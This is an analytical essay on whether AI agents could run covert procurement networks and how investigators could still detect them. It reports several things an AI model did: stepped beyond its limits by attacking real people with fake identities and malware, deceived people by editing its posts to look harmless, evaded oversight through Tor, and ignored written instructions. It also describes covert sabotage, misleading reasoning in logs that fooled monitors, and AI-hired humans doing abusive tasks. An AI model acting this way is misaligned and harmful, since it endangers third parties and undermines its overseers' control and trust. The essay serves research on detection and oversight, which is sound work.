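A stronger model came much closer to running a set of front companies, although nobody had asked it to. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks. It ran the exercise 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of these were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5.

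In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. It also told a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*).

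The attempt failed because the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was also suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI judged that in several cases the outcome was close and depended on human vigilance.

Monitoring by AISI's own security staff picked up data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network that Mythos 5 had used to get round restrictions on GitHub. The attempt to hide set off the alert, much as a tanker can attract attention by switching off its transmitter.

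The agents also reused identities. One posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for using the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used those accounts. Anyone who examined the accounts could have connected runs that were supposed to be independent, just as the shared telephone number connected Harbour Tools with Eastgate Bearings.

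This weakens the idea that software would reuse details less often than people because it never gets tired or lazy. An existing account is useful to an agent for the same reason it is useful to a North Korean IT worker. An operator could tell his agents to keep their accounts separate, but only if he anticipated the problem.

The incident is limited as evidence of a deliberate cover story. In some runs, a faulty instruction had led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. It is also unclear when Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people.

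The episode lasted no more than four days, from 25 to 28 July, whereas Karl Lee supplied Iran's missile programme for years. Over a longer period, a supplier might write back after eight months with a question about the warranty, and the answer would have to match what the buyer had said at the start. An AI system with a good archive might handle this better than a forgetful person, but four days of activity can't show whether it would.

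### What an agent remembers

AI agents can also lose information during long tasks. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so developers often have it replace the record of its earlier work with a summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out what the buyer told a supplier in March, the agent won't have that detail in November unless it stored it elsewhere.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used these summaries to test how far an agent's notes control what it does. They cut the record of the GitHub attack off just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model carry on in a simulation. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. When the researchers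 also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

If a network's agent had a note telling it never to mention Iran to a supplier, and ignored the note just as often, in 12% of orders, the chance of at least one slip over twenty orders would be about 92% (1 − 0.88^20). The real figure would probably be much lower, because the note in the experiment obstructed the agent's goal, while a rule about secrecy would usually help the agent get the spindle. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that operators would normally put such a rule in the agent's main instructions, not in a summary. Still, the result fits with Mona's repeated impersonations, and telling an agent not to do something makes it less likely but does not rule it out.

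### Gaps in the story

Nobody can prepare a cover story for every question. The spindle maker might ask how many printing presses the repair shop looks after, and the purchasing officer may not have thought of a number. A sensible clerk would promise to find out, but an AI agent might make one up.

The risk depends on how often the model guesses instead of admitting it does not know. Suppose, for illustration, that one model makes up an answer for 5% of the gaps in its story and another for 60%.

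If a supplier found two gaps, the agent would invent at least one answer about 10% of the time with the first model and about 84% of the time with the second. But an invented number would help expose the network only if somebody compared it with another number.

Adding agents creates more answers to compare. Twelve agents dealing with twelve firms make 66 pairs that could contradict each other. A shared file of agreed facts would prevent most contradictions, but it would also put the whole cover story in one place, like the North Korean team's database of 135 invented identities.

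Agents built on the same model might agree even without a file. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, warn that such agents are more likely to settle on the same course of action without communicating. This could help a cover story, because the agents might fill a gap in the same way and leave no messages to intercept. It could also give them away, because if three supposedly unrelated repair shops in different ports all look after exactly 14 presses, an investigator has a reason to examine them together.

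### Would an AI agent inform on its operator?

An agent can reveal a secret without meaning to betray anyone. Luna told job applicants that it was an AI if they asked, but did not always volunteer this at the start of a call. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that in an earlier trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, people quickly manipulated an agent that ran a vending machine. An undercover seller might similarly be able to talk an AI buyer into naming the real end user.

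To defect, an agent has to decide to inform on the network. A purchasing agent would have the means to do so, since its job is to write to strangers. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes WhistleBench, a set of test cases that Agrawal and colleagues built to measure how likely a language model is to report wrongdoing on its own initiative. Emailing a government official, a media contact or an internal authority without the user's approval counts as an attempt, and so does secretly saving incriminating correspondence where the agent has no permission to put it.

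That definition includes many actions that would not help an investigator. An agent that reported the spindle order to an "internal authority" might be writing to the purchasing officer. A secretly saved file would help only someone who later found the computer. An estimate of how often real defections would occur in an AI-run network would have to count only reports to outsiders, made by agents busy with a long purchasing task.

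Models seem much less likely to consider harm when they are busy with a task. Järviniemi and colleagues also asked models separately whether the attack would harm real people, and six of the seven tested frequently continued it in circumstances where they said it would. Models considered possible harm in 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

So a model that would call the spindle order illegal if asked might place it anyway. These experiments measured whether models stopped, which is easier than reporting somebody, so they give little reason to expect frequent defections. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and did not attack. It may have behaved better partly because it more often suspected that it was being tested. If so, its restraint might not carry over to a real network, although operators would find it hard to rely on an agent that kept suspecting a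 test.

An agent that objects to its work can also sabotage it instead of reporting it. In 2026, Anthropic tested models for covert sabotage, in which a model secretly changes the work rather than refusing or raising the alarm, using a fictional project at an AI company. Several models intervened without permission but disclosed what they had done. In a procurement network, an agent that secretly ordered the wrong spindle would delay the workshop without giving investigators any information. If it disclosed the change, it would probably tell the purchasing officer, who could then replace it.

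### Leniency for software

People in a conspiracy often talk because they fear that someone else will talk first. Competition authorities exploit this fear by giving immunity to the first cartel member to confess. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, the manufacturer MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel.

A simple inequality shows how this works. Let G be what a participant expects to gain by staying silent, S the penalty if the scheme comes out, q the chance that somebody else exposes it, and R the value of confessing first. Confessing pays when:

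R > G − qS

Suppose the forwarder's clerk expects to earn another $20,000 from the network and considers a conviction as bad as losing $200,000. A confession would bring him immunity but no reward, so R is zero. He does better by staying silent as long as q is below 10%. If he hears that a colleague has hired a lawyer, q may rise above 10%, and he should then try to reach the prosecutors first.

An AI agent in the clerk's place earns no commission and can't go to prison, so G and S have no obvious value. Idowu and colleagues propose substitutes for agents that might collude on a shared platform, for example to fix prices, and the proposal could extend to agents that buy goods. The platform could give every agent a trust score and cut badly behaved agents off from tools or valuable trading partners. The first agent to report a scheme and hand over its records would keep its standing, and agents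 that reported later would get less leniency. For agents that learn from rewards, the platform could build the penalty into the reward.

The platform could also employ informers. A "shadow" agent would watch the others without trading and be rewarded only for detecting collusion. Ordinary agents could collect a bounty if an overseer confirmed their reports.

In a scheme by Banerjee that Idowu and colleagues describe, the platform promises to top up the revenue of the first agent to break a price-fixing arrangement, but only if the other agents then cut their prices to punish it. The promise should give each agent an incentive to defect first, and prices should return to normal without the platform having to pay. Human defectors also need protection from revenge, but a software agent needs a different kind of protection than a human witness does.

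All of this depends on an overseer who controls the place where the agents meet. The missile workshop would not install one, but an online marketplace for machine parts might, and its informers could then watch the front company's agent along with every other buyer's. A business whose own agents were ordering controlled equipment without being told to would have an even stronger reason to install one.

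Slavkovik and colleagues set out rules under which such a business could accept reports from machines. An agent would normally have to report first to internal compliance staff, but in urgent cases it could go straight to an independent auditor or a regulator. Its report would count as protected whistleblowing only if it met conditions including these. The agent must have had privileged access to the information, and its report must allege real wrongdoing and give a coherent account that no reliable evidence contradicts. The system would then replace the agent's name with a pseudonym and open an investigation.

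These rules protect only reports about the "producer", the organization that makes or deploys the agent. Slavkovik and colleagues treat reports about a user as exceptions to confidentiality, and they favour strong privacy for people at home, with good reason, since few people would want a household device that calls the police whenever it suspects something. But this also benefits a purchasing officer who merely uses somebody else's agent, because a report about him would not be protected. If he deploys his own agent, the report could qualify, but he controls the channels through which the agent would have to send it.

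### Choosing an informer, and copying one

The main objection to relying on AI defectors is that the operator chooses the model. He can't be sure before hiring a person whether that person's conscience will lead him to defect, but he can test software beforehand, replace a model that refuses, or retrain one that he runs himself. Idowu and colleagues raise a related problem with penalties, which become ineffective if an operator can easily reset or slightly modify an agent and present it as new.

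This objection is much weaker when a company's agents start buying equipment that nobody asked for. The company chose its model for lawful work, so it has no reason to avoid one that reports wrongdoing. Its managers might want such a model, as long as it reported to them first.

Another objection is that copies of a model tend to decide alike. If twenty people each had a 5% chance of informing on a network and decided independently, the chance of at least one informing would be about 64%. If twenty copies of a model each had the same 5% chance but always made the same choice, it would be 5%.

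But copies don't always make the same choice. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at AISI. Differences in the set-up probably explain part of this variation, but chance also plays a role, because a model can respond differently to the same text. The true figure for twenty copies therefore probably lies between 5% and 64%. If an operator gave the same model thousands of tasks, a rare impulse to report would also have thousands of chances to appear.

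Dividing a network's work among several companies' models would make its agents less alike. Idowu and colleagues cite a study by Keppo and colleagues in which using a wider variety of algorithms reduced collusion among AI agents. A mixture of models might also be less reliable at keeping a secret. But an agent that sees only a request for freight prices has nothing to report. Human helpers often learn more than they need to because they meet and gossip, while an operator can limit more strictly what each piece of software receives.

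False reports may be the most burdensome problem. Suppose AI agents handle a million orders a year, of which 100 are illegal. If they reported half of the illegal orders and one in a thousand of the lawful ones, they would file about 50 correct reports and 1,000 false ones. Officials would have to investigate about 21 reports for each real case. These numbers are invented, but illegal orders are certainly rare compared with lawful ones, so even careful agents would raise many false alarms.

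People make false reports too, but they can usually supply an email or a document and answer questions about it. Idowu and colleagues warn that an agent's report may rest on summaries or probabilities that are hard to check, and that agents could learn to falsely accuse their competitors. Requiring agents to attach original documents to their reports would help with both problems. For example, an investigator could quickly check a false end-use statement and the workshop's delivery address.

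### Logs as witnesses

Investigators may not need an AI agent to defect if they can obtain its records. An agent's messages, actions and stored memory can all leave records, and the system may also keep the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 changed its public posts to look innocent, but AISI had the transcripts of the run, so its staff could see what the posts had said before and what the agent had considered doing next. The Tinners, by contrast, kept quiet about their weapon designs when the CIA questioned them.

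Investigators can also rerun an AI agent's decision under different conditions, which they could never do with a human witness. Järviniemi and colleagues returned Mythos 5 to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, changed what it knew and watched what it did, and they could repeat this as often as they liked. With a seized system, investigators could use the same method to test whether an agent would still have disguised an order if its operator had never mentioned sanctions. This could help to show whether the deception came from the operator's instructions or from the model. Investigators would need the model as well as the logs, and the test would give only a probability.

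A prosecutor would learn more from watching the agent work than from asking it about its actions. Mythos 5 could say that an attack would harm real people and then carry it out, so its answers to questions were a poor guide to its behaviour.

Logs can also reveal incidents long after they happen, if somebody reads them properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had missed a set of transcripts, and when it checked those in August it found a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four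 incidents and no others as serious.

The transcripts were unchanged in August, when a human witness might have forgotten what happened in January, but they had been no use for seven months because nobody had looked at them. Anthropic also owned the records, could read them and knew how its own tests worked. Police with a seized computer would lack these advantages, and a network could encrypt or delete its logs.

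The reasoning in a log may also be misleading. In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic found clear evidence in the environment that the model was on the real internet, and the model's actions were consistent with knowing this. In the later experiments, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking the maintainer was not real. One was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers use such assistants.

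Excuses like these can mislead whoever reads the log. Anthropic's automated monitor would probably not have flagged the company's own incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An agent that bought the spindle might write that the repair shop was surely genuine, and an investigator who relied on this would conclude nobody had intended a crime. The operator's instructions, the delivery address and the payments would be better evidence, because they show what the network did and for whom.

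## The people an AI-run buying network would still need

A delivery address also leads investigators to people, because somebody has to be there when the spindle arrives. If the purchasing officer replaces his cousin with software that handles the whole order, he and some of his colleagues at the workshop still know what the spindle is for. The order will involve other people too, because the law requires a named person, a bank or supplier insists on dealing with one, or somebody has to carry and fit the heavy spindle.

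### The order without the cousin

The front company needs names for the company register. Current Argentine law does not provide for a company without people, and a company's partners need human identification, according to El Cronista's *Empresas sin humanos en Argentina*. Requirements may be looser elsewhere. John Nay, who heads the company Norm Ai, argued in 2023 that nothing in the law of several American states clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez recall this argument in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). Arnold adds that some business-service firms now let software register companies directly.

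Where the register does require a human name, the name may be that of a local man who signs for a fee. He doesn't need to know what the company buys, but he may receive letters from the bank and the tax office, and he could take them to the police. If the name is invented, there is no signatory to go to the police, but an investigator can check whether the person exists.

The bank's compliance officer has to establish who owns the company and may ask to see the director. She can check the ownership papers and the payments, and report her suspicions to the authorities. Some electronic checks, such as Sweden's BankID, also require a human identity. There may be less human contact once the account is open. Arnold describes how banks increasingly let software manage accounts and make payments, so months of routine transfers could go through without anyone checking them.

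No law requires a human to sell the spindle, and suppliers already sell many standard parts through websites. But buying a precision part usually involves a quotation and some technical questions, which let the salesperson check whether the buyer understands its own machine. She can refer a doubtful order to her employer's export-control staff or to the licensing authority.

The forwarder's clerk may never speak to anyone from the front company, but he can see from the booking where the crate is going next. The driver sees what kind of building he delivers to, and the customs officer can order the crate opened. All of them can do their jobs without knowing about the missile workshop.

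In the port city, somebody has to take delivery of the crate and store it until it moves on. Somebody also has to sign a lease for the building, as Andon Labs did for Mona's café. Warehouse workers may notice that a spindle meant for a local repair shop leaves the country with a new label. Like the people who host laptops for North Korean IT workers, they can see something odd without understanding it.

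The technician who fits the spindle knows where he works and probably knows that the manufacturer would not have sold the part to his employer. But he is unlikely to report the diversion, because the authorities around him want the machine to work. He might still reveal it by accident if he asked the manufacturer for help with a fault.

The technician would be much more useful if a company's own AI agents had ordered the spindle without being told to, because he would only have to ask his manager who wanted it.

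The table also includes inspections, which can create work for people that the purchase itself does not.

| Stage | Why it involves a person | Must that person know the purpose? | What the person can see | Whom the person could tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director or declared owner | Law, in many countries | No | Their name on company papers, official letters | Company registry, bank, police |
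| Bank checks | Law and bank policy | No | Ownership papers, payments | Bank managers, financial authorities |
| Sale | Business practice | No | The part, its stated use and destination | Employer's export staff, licensing authority |
| Freight | Mostly physics | No | Route, labels, delivery site | Employer, customs, police |
| Customs | Law | No | Declaration, and the goods if the officer opens the crate | Own service, which can stop the shipment |
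| Receipt and storage | Physics, and business practice for the lease | No | New labels, how long the crate stays, who collects it | Landlord, carrier, police |
| Installation | Physics | Not fully, but they know where the part ended up | Serial number, the machine and often its products | Manufacturer, own manager, a foreign government |
| Inspection | Law or the sales contract | Inspectors no; people who stage a false site usually learn that it is false | Whether the goods are there and the stated user is real | Manufacturer, export-control authority |

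Most of these people work for somebody else, so the purchasing officer can't replace them as he replaced his cousin. If their employers automated the jobs, investigators would depend on what the employers' software detected and recorded.

### Naming the owner of a company that software runs

Under the Financial Action Task Force's standard definition, a beneficial owner must be a human being. Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner?* (2025) examines how this definition applies as AI takes over. A person who uses AI to invent a false director or automate registrations is still the owner, however hard they are to find. The definition starts to fail when a person registers a company but leaves every decision to AI. A founder who only paid for the AI service may have no real influence over the company, though the law could still treat them as its owner.

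In the hardest case, someone asks an AI system to make money, and the system decides on its own to set up a company. That person may own no part of the company. ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists, carries a warning that AI could make the concept of beneficial ownership "increasingly obsolete".

Companies without a visible human owner already exist. Tax Justice Network describes John, who sets up two companies that own each other. No human appears in the chain of ownership, but John still manages the bank accounts and signs the contracts, so an investigator can find him by asking who makes the decisions. If an AI made those decisions, the investigator might find only software.

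The missile workshop's purchasing officer told the software to obtain a particular spindle. He resembles the person in another of Tax Justice Network's examples, whose program buys gold whenever the price falls below a set amount and who therefore still counts as being in control. The problem in the officer's case is more practical than legal, because it is hard to prove that he gave the instruction. The legal problem is more serious if a company's agents set up a subsidiary that nobody asked for and use it to buy equipment, because no human decided on the purchase.

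Tax Justice Network proposes that the definition should also cover anyone who benefits from the company, especially financially. Colombia already considers the right to receive dividends. Registries might then have to collect information about bank accounts and payments as well as passports. This would help investigators find a fraudster who takes the profits, but the spindle's front company may never make a profit, and the workshop benefits by getting the spindle. A definition based only on money might cover the director who signs for a fee and miss the workshop, so investigators would still have to find out who received the goods.

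Two governments have proposed special forms of company for AI. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill, would let an AI agent manage a company in a supervised test programme. The company would have a single owner, either a person or a Delaware company. Applicants would have to name a human contact. Before dealing with anyone, the company would have to disclose who was behind the test and how to complain about it.

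The bill also presumes that an AI agent intended whatever it did, along with any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. Intent would otherwise be difficult to establish. If the spindle's buyer were such a company, this presumption could help a court hold the company responsible for a false end-use statement, but it would not prove that the purchasing officer had intended the deception.

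Most of the programme's records would be closed to the public, a concern Quinn raises in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026). Federal agencies and grand juries could still obtain them, but independent researchers like those who traced Karl Lee's companies could not. As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the draft bill in the state legislature.

Argentina's government has gone further and sent its congress a bill for "non-human corporations", which would not need shareholders. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, even the most autonomous version would still need people. A human legal representative would act where the law requires a person's signature, and a human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations when it was formed.

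A covert network would have little reason to apply for either scheme when it could register an ordinary company without mentioning the software. But if AI-run companies become common, a front company with no visible staff will look less suspicious. Such companies may also become numerous. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarizes Claudio Zucca's argument that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners can divide their business among many of them. If the law still required a human name for each one, the same few willing people would probably be named repeatedly, which would link the companies.

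### Strangers hired by software

Since February 2026, AI agents have been able to hire people through RentAHuman, a website built for this purpose. Semafor reported that one agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid somebody to deliver more.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 job postings publicly visible on the site on 20 February. Ninety-nine of them (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post jobs without using the ordinary web pages. This is not a count of AI employers, because people can also use these channels and an AI agent can operate a web page.

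Mehta and Deshkumar labelled the postings separately and then settled their disagreements. They found six classes of abuse: reconnaissance or checking facts on the ground (12 postings), creating accounts for fraud (8), social-media manipulation (5), abusing referral schemes (5), posing as someone else (4) and getting help with login codes (1). These total 35, but in the same study they count 51 abusive postings when testing detection methods, and they do not explain the difference.

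The median price was $25 per worker across all the postings, abusive or not, except two jokes. Identity work paid more, at about $60 an hour, but only four postings gave that figure. One advertiser wanted an engineer to pose as somebody else in job interviews and daily meetings. A buying network could hire someone in much the same way to pose as a company's director when a bank asks to meet one.

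Workers saw only their own task. One automated system posted seven jobs that involved telephoning a public library, for example to confirm its opening hours. A worker who took one of these jobs could not tell whether the employer was updating a directory or planning a burglary. The site's labels didn't help, because they identified the poster as human in 300 of the 303 postings.

But investigators who could see many postings together would have noticed more. One account posted 20 jobs under three different names, typically 28 seconds apart. Mehta and Deshkumar also found 55 groups of postings with nearly identical titles. Some postings told workers to send their results to an internet address that every computer uses to refer to itself, so a worker who followed the instruction would have sent the results to their own computer. A person writing the posting would probably have caught the mistake.

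Mehta and Deshkumar then tested seven simple rules, such as looking for requests to create accounts or to move the conversation to another messaging service. The rules flagged 52 postings, or 17.2%, and only one of these was harmless. But they wrote the rules after labelling the postings and tested them on the same postings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. An advertisement for someone to receive a crate and hold it for collection might not trigger any of them.

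The sample also gives little evidence about what such helpers can do for a procurement network. It covers about two weeks, and more than half the postings date from the site's launch week. Over 90% of the jobs allowed remote work, and none of the six classes of abuse involved controlled goods. Workers had filled only 0.8% of the available places. One researcher applied for a job following an Instagram page and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

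The size of the market is uncertain. Semafor reported more than 11,000 job advertisements, but the 303 postings offered a total of 12,049 places, so Semafor's figure probably counts places. Human employers also post abusive jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for human employers, involved abuse.

### An inspection with dummy servers

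Inspections can make a network do physical work long after the goods have been shipped. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an indictment made public in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two other men. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. The company allegedly claimed to be the end user and had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

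In August 2025 the manufacturer audited the servers. According to the indictment, the real ones had already gone to China, so the defendants filled the storage sites with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were non-working replicas. They allegedly reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. Before that visit, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded one of the defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker unpacking the dummies in a rented warehouse, moving labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer, and repacking everything.

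Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, Freifeld reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea was part of a deal with prosecutors, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. The claims against Liaw and Chang remain allegations. Super Micro is not a defendant and has said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

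If the allegations are true, software could have handled much of the correspondence, ordered the dummy servers and prepared answers for the auditors. Somebody would still have had to move the serial-number stickers onto the dummies. A network might hire a stranger for a day to do this, but anyone who labels thousands of fake servers before an inspection is likely to realize that something is wrong. The maker of the replicas might wonder about them too.

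The inspection also gave investigators a place and a date. A network can send emails from anywhere, but it has to show an inspector the goods where it claims to keep them, and its helpers have to get there first. In this case, the cameras recorded the preparations as well as the equipment. The Department of Justice does not say whether this footage started the investigation or only supported it later.

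Such visits can come too late. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million in servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, months before the audit. A network buying a single spindle would need only one convincing replica and a room that looked like a repair shop, so preparing for an inspection would take much less work than in the server case.

### Many strangers or a few accomplices

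A network that replaced its accomplices with unwitting helpers might leave nobody able to inform on it. Each helper would know about only one parcel or telephone call, so he could not name the workshop. Prosecutors could not offer him a lighter sentence, because he would have committed no crime. Arnold warns that AI could even turn a company's employee into an "unwitting insider" by writing convincing messages tailored to that person.

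But each helper is also a witness whom the network barely knows. Family loyalty and shared guilt gave the cousin reasons to keep quiet. A stranger paid $25 to receive a crate has no such reasons, and would probably show a police officer the messages as soon as the officer asked. He may also gossip, complain about late payment or ask the forwarder what is inside.

Whether replacing accomplices with strangers makes the network safer depends on how many strangers it needs for each accomplice. In the earlier example, three accomplices, each with a 2% chance per year of exposing the network, had about a 26% chance of exposing it within five years. If the network instead used 60 helpers a year, each with a 0.1% chance of exposing it, the five-year risk would also be about 26%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how a network can be no safer with helpers who are each twenty times less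 likely to expose it, if it needs twenty times as many of them.

The helpers' tasks matter at least as much as their number. Most people given a job like storing a crate would probably never contact the police, because they would have no reason to suspect anything. But someone who poses as a director, replaces a label or stages a workshop can see the deception. Networks would therefore gain most from using strangers for work that is innocent in itself. Inspections and identity checks make that harder because they create jobs in which the helper has to take part in the deception.

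Unwitting helpers are also more useful for continuing an investigation than for starting one. Once officers have found the crate, the person who stored it can tell them who collected it, and the forwarder can tell them where it went, even if neither understands the whole scheme. A marketplace that arranged several of the jobs might hold the most useful evidence, since its records could connect helpers who have never met. If the network used several marketplaces, investigators would have to combine their records to connect the helpers.

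### What robots could take over

Robots could replace some of the remaining human helpers. As of late 2026, they can move goods around warehouses and pick and pack parts on production lines, and driverless vehicles can carry loads on some routes. These machines work best with familiar objects in prepared places. General-purpose AI models can also control humanoid robots in simple tasks, but not yet reliably enough for one to be sent alone into an unfamiliar building.

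Receiving and storing a standard crate could therefore be automated, at least in a suitable warehouse. Irregular work is harder. A robot would struggle to open a damaged crate in a crowded storeroom, peel off an old label without tearing it, or fit and align a precision spindle in an unfamiliar machine. It also could not pass for the owner of a repair shop when an inspector visited.

The network would also have to get the robot, and its manufacturer would probably know who bought it. A technician would have to repair it, and somebody would have to rent the building it worked in. Its cameras and control software might record what it handled. Using a robot to avoid paying a warehouse worker could therefore create several new contacts and a better record of what happened to the crate.

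This matters less inside the missile workshop, which could install robots where outside investigators couldn't see them. But the people there were already the least likely to report the order. Robots at the port would belong to the port operator or the forwarder, so the network could not instruct them to ignore a crate or delete their records.

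## Detection methods that do not wait for a human lapse

The port operator's robots would record where the crate went even if nobody in the network had made a mistake, taken a bribe or talked. Payments, company filings and internet traffic also leave records, but investigators have to find the few that matter among millions of legitimate ones. Investigators can also generate new evidence, for example by visiting the repair shop that is supposed to receive the spindle.

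### Traces of an AI system at work

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems that operate outside human control. The researchers, working through Arcadia Impact, interviewed 14 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, AI safety and the tracking of weapons programmes from open sources. They then rated 12 kinds of trace by how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal. They left out AI that people deliberately use to do harm, so the study applies most directly to a company whose own agents buy controlled equipment that nobody asked for, and only by analogy to the missile workshop's network.

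Purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings scored high for feasibility and medium for value. An analyst might notice that an organization had begun buying from fewer suppliers, or that contract changes kept widening what its AI system could do. Bollinger and colleagues imagine a defence ministry whose logistics system gradually buys and reroutes supplies against its commanders' intentions, while giving explanations that satisfy its overseers. Public bodies publish many such records, some going back decades, so an analyst could compare purchases before and after the system took over. Private companies publish far less, and a front company may publish nothing beyond its registration.

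Excessive thoroughness scored high on both counts. One expert argued that human attackers do only what they need to, while an AI system has no such reason to stop. An AI might disguise a whole program, for example, when a person might disguise only one function. In procurement, a small repair shop might answer a simple question about its presses with a 20-page technical file. However, the rating rests on interviews with only three people. Honest customers also use AI to write their emails, and suppliers couldn't use length to spot a covert buyer if every customer sent 20 pages.

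Repeated technical habits scored medium on both. An engineer suggested that agents may favour certain domain names or cloud providers, or put emojis in odd places in routine system messages. Like the near-identical job postings on RentAHuman, such habits could link front companies that share no director or telephone number. But they would identify the model, not its user, and a popular model would leave the same marks on thousands of honest companies' websites. One interviewee also objected that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each job, so there may be no shared signature to find.

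Monitoring internet traffic to the few companies that host powerful models scored medium for feasibility and high for value. Anyone observing the network would see an agent contact its host at every step of its reasoning, though only the AI company could read the messages. One interviewee called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today". But honest developers send so much of the same kind of traffic that only unusual volume or timing would stand out.

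A network that runs its own model avoids this traffic. Several interviewees doubted that this was a serious problem yet, because models on consumer hardware reason poorly. One said that running a leading model takes at least eight to sixteen specialized processors. That might stop a small smuggling ring, but probably not a state that can afford a missile programme. But the state might first have to smuggle in the processors, since the most advanced ones are also controlled goods.

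Bollinger and colleagues say that nobody has validated their framework on real incidents, because none had been confirmed when they wrote. The AISI incident, in which Mythos 5 invented identities to get its code approved, happened a month later and is at least a partial test. Network traffic monitoring raised the alarm, but AISI was watching its own systems, and an outside observer would have seen much less. A security engineer said of attempts to flag unusual computer activity automatically that "we never really succeeded at that". Rules that people had written for known threats worked better in practice.

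### A controlled test on payments

*Project Hertha* (BIS Innovation Hub, 2025) gives figures that support the engineer's experience. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, ran the project with the Bank of England. They wanted to know whether the operator of a payment system, who sees transfers between many banks, could help those banks find criminal accounts.

The project generated artificial transactions because no suitable set of real ones existed. The data covered one year and contained 308 million transactions among 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks. The researchers included 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, which involved about 1% of the accounts. Each bank could see everything about its own customers, while the payment operator could see only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer, with codes in place of names.

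The researchers trained detection models on seven types of scheme from the first nine months, then tested them on the last three months. The test included three types that were not in the training data. Each model flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. The table shows the share of criminal accounts flagged under each arrangement.

| Type of scheme | Banks alone | Payment operator alone | Banks using the operator's risk scores |
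|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 52% | 48% | 57% |
| New | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All | 44% | 39% | 49% |

With the operator's help, the banks found 12% more criminal accounts overall and 26% more of those in new schemes. The project measured the 26% gain against banks that were already using machine learning, so it came from seeing more of the network and not from switching to AI. Arnold mistakenly describes it as an improvement over older systems that apply fixed rules.

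Even with this help, the detection rate fell from 57% for known schemes to 41% for new ones. A network that kept changing its methods would therefore be harder to find, but far from undetectable. More advanced models narrowed the gap somewhat, and one more than doubled the payment operator's score for new schemes on a measure that combines finding criminal accounts with avoiding false alarms.

Models that looked for unusual behaviour without learning from past cases did much worse. They found 8% of the accounts in known schemes and 5% in new ones, and between 92% and 95% of their alarms were false. Good detection thus depends on confirmed cases, and in procurement many of those came to light because somebody made a mistake or talked. Pattern detection can catch a network that has made no mistakes, but if AI-run networks made fewer of them, investigators would have fewer new examples to train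 their models on.

The figures are also weak evidence of how often the method would catch a procurement network. The data covered one country and contained no business accounts, and the researchers did not use sanctions lists or ownership records. Many of the simulated launderers moved money rapidly through several accounts, whereas a front company that pays one invoice for one spindle may look like any other importer.

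### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, for the same reason that most reports by AI agents would be false: illegal orders are rare. Let b be the share of orders that are illegal, r the share of illegal orders that the detector flags, and f the share of honest orders that it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is then:

rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

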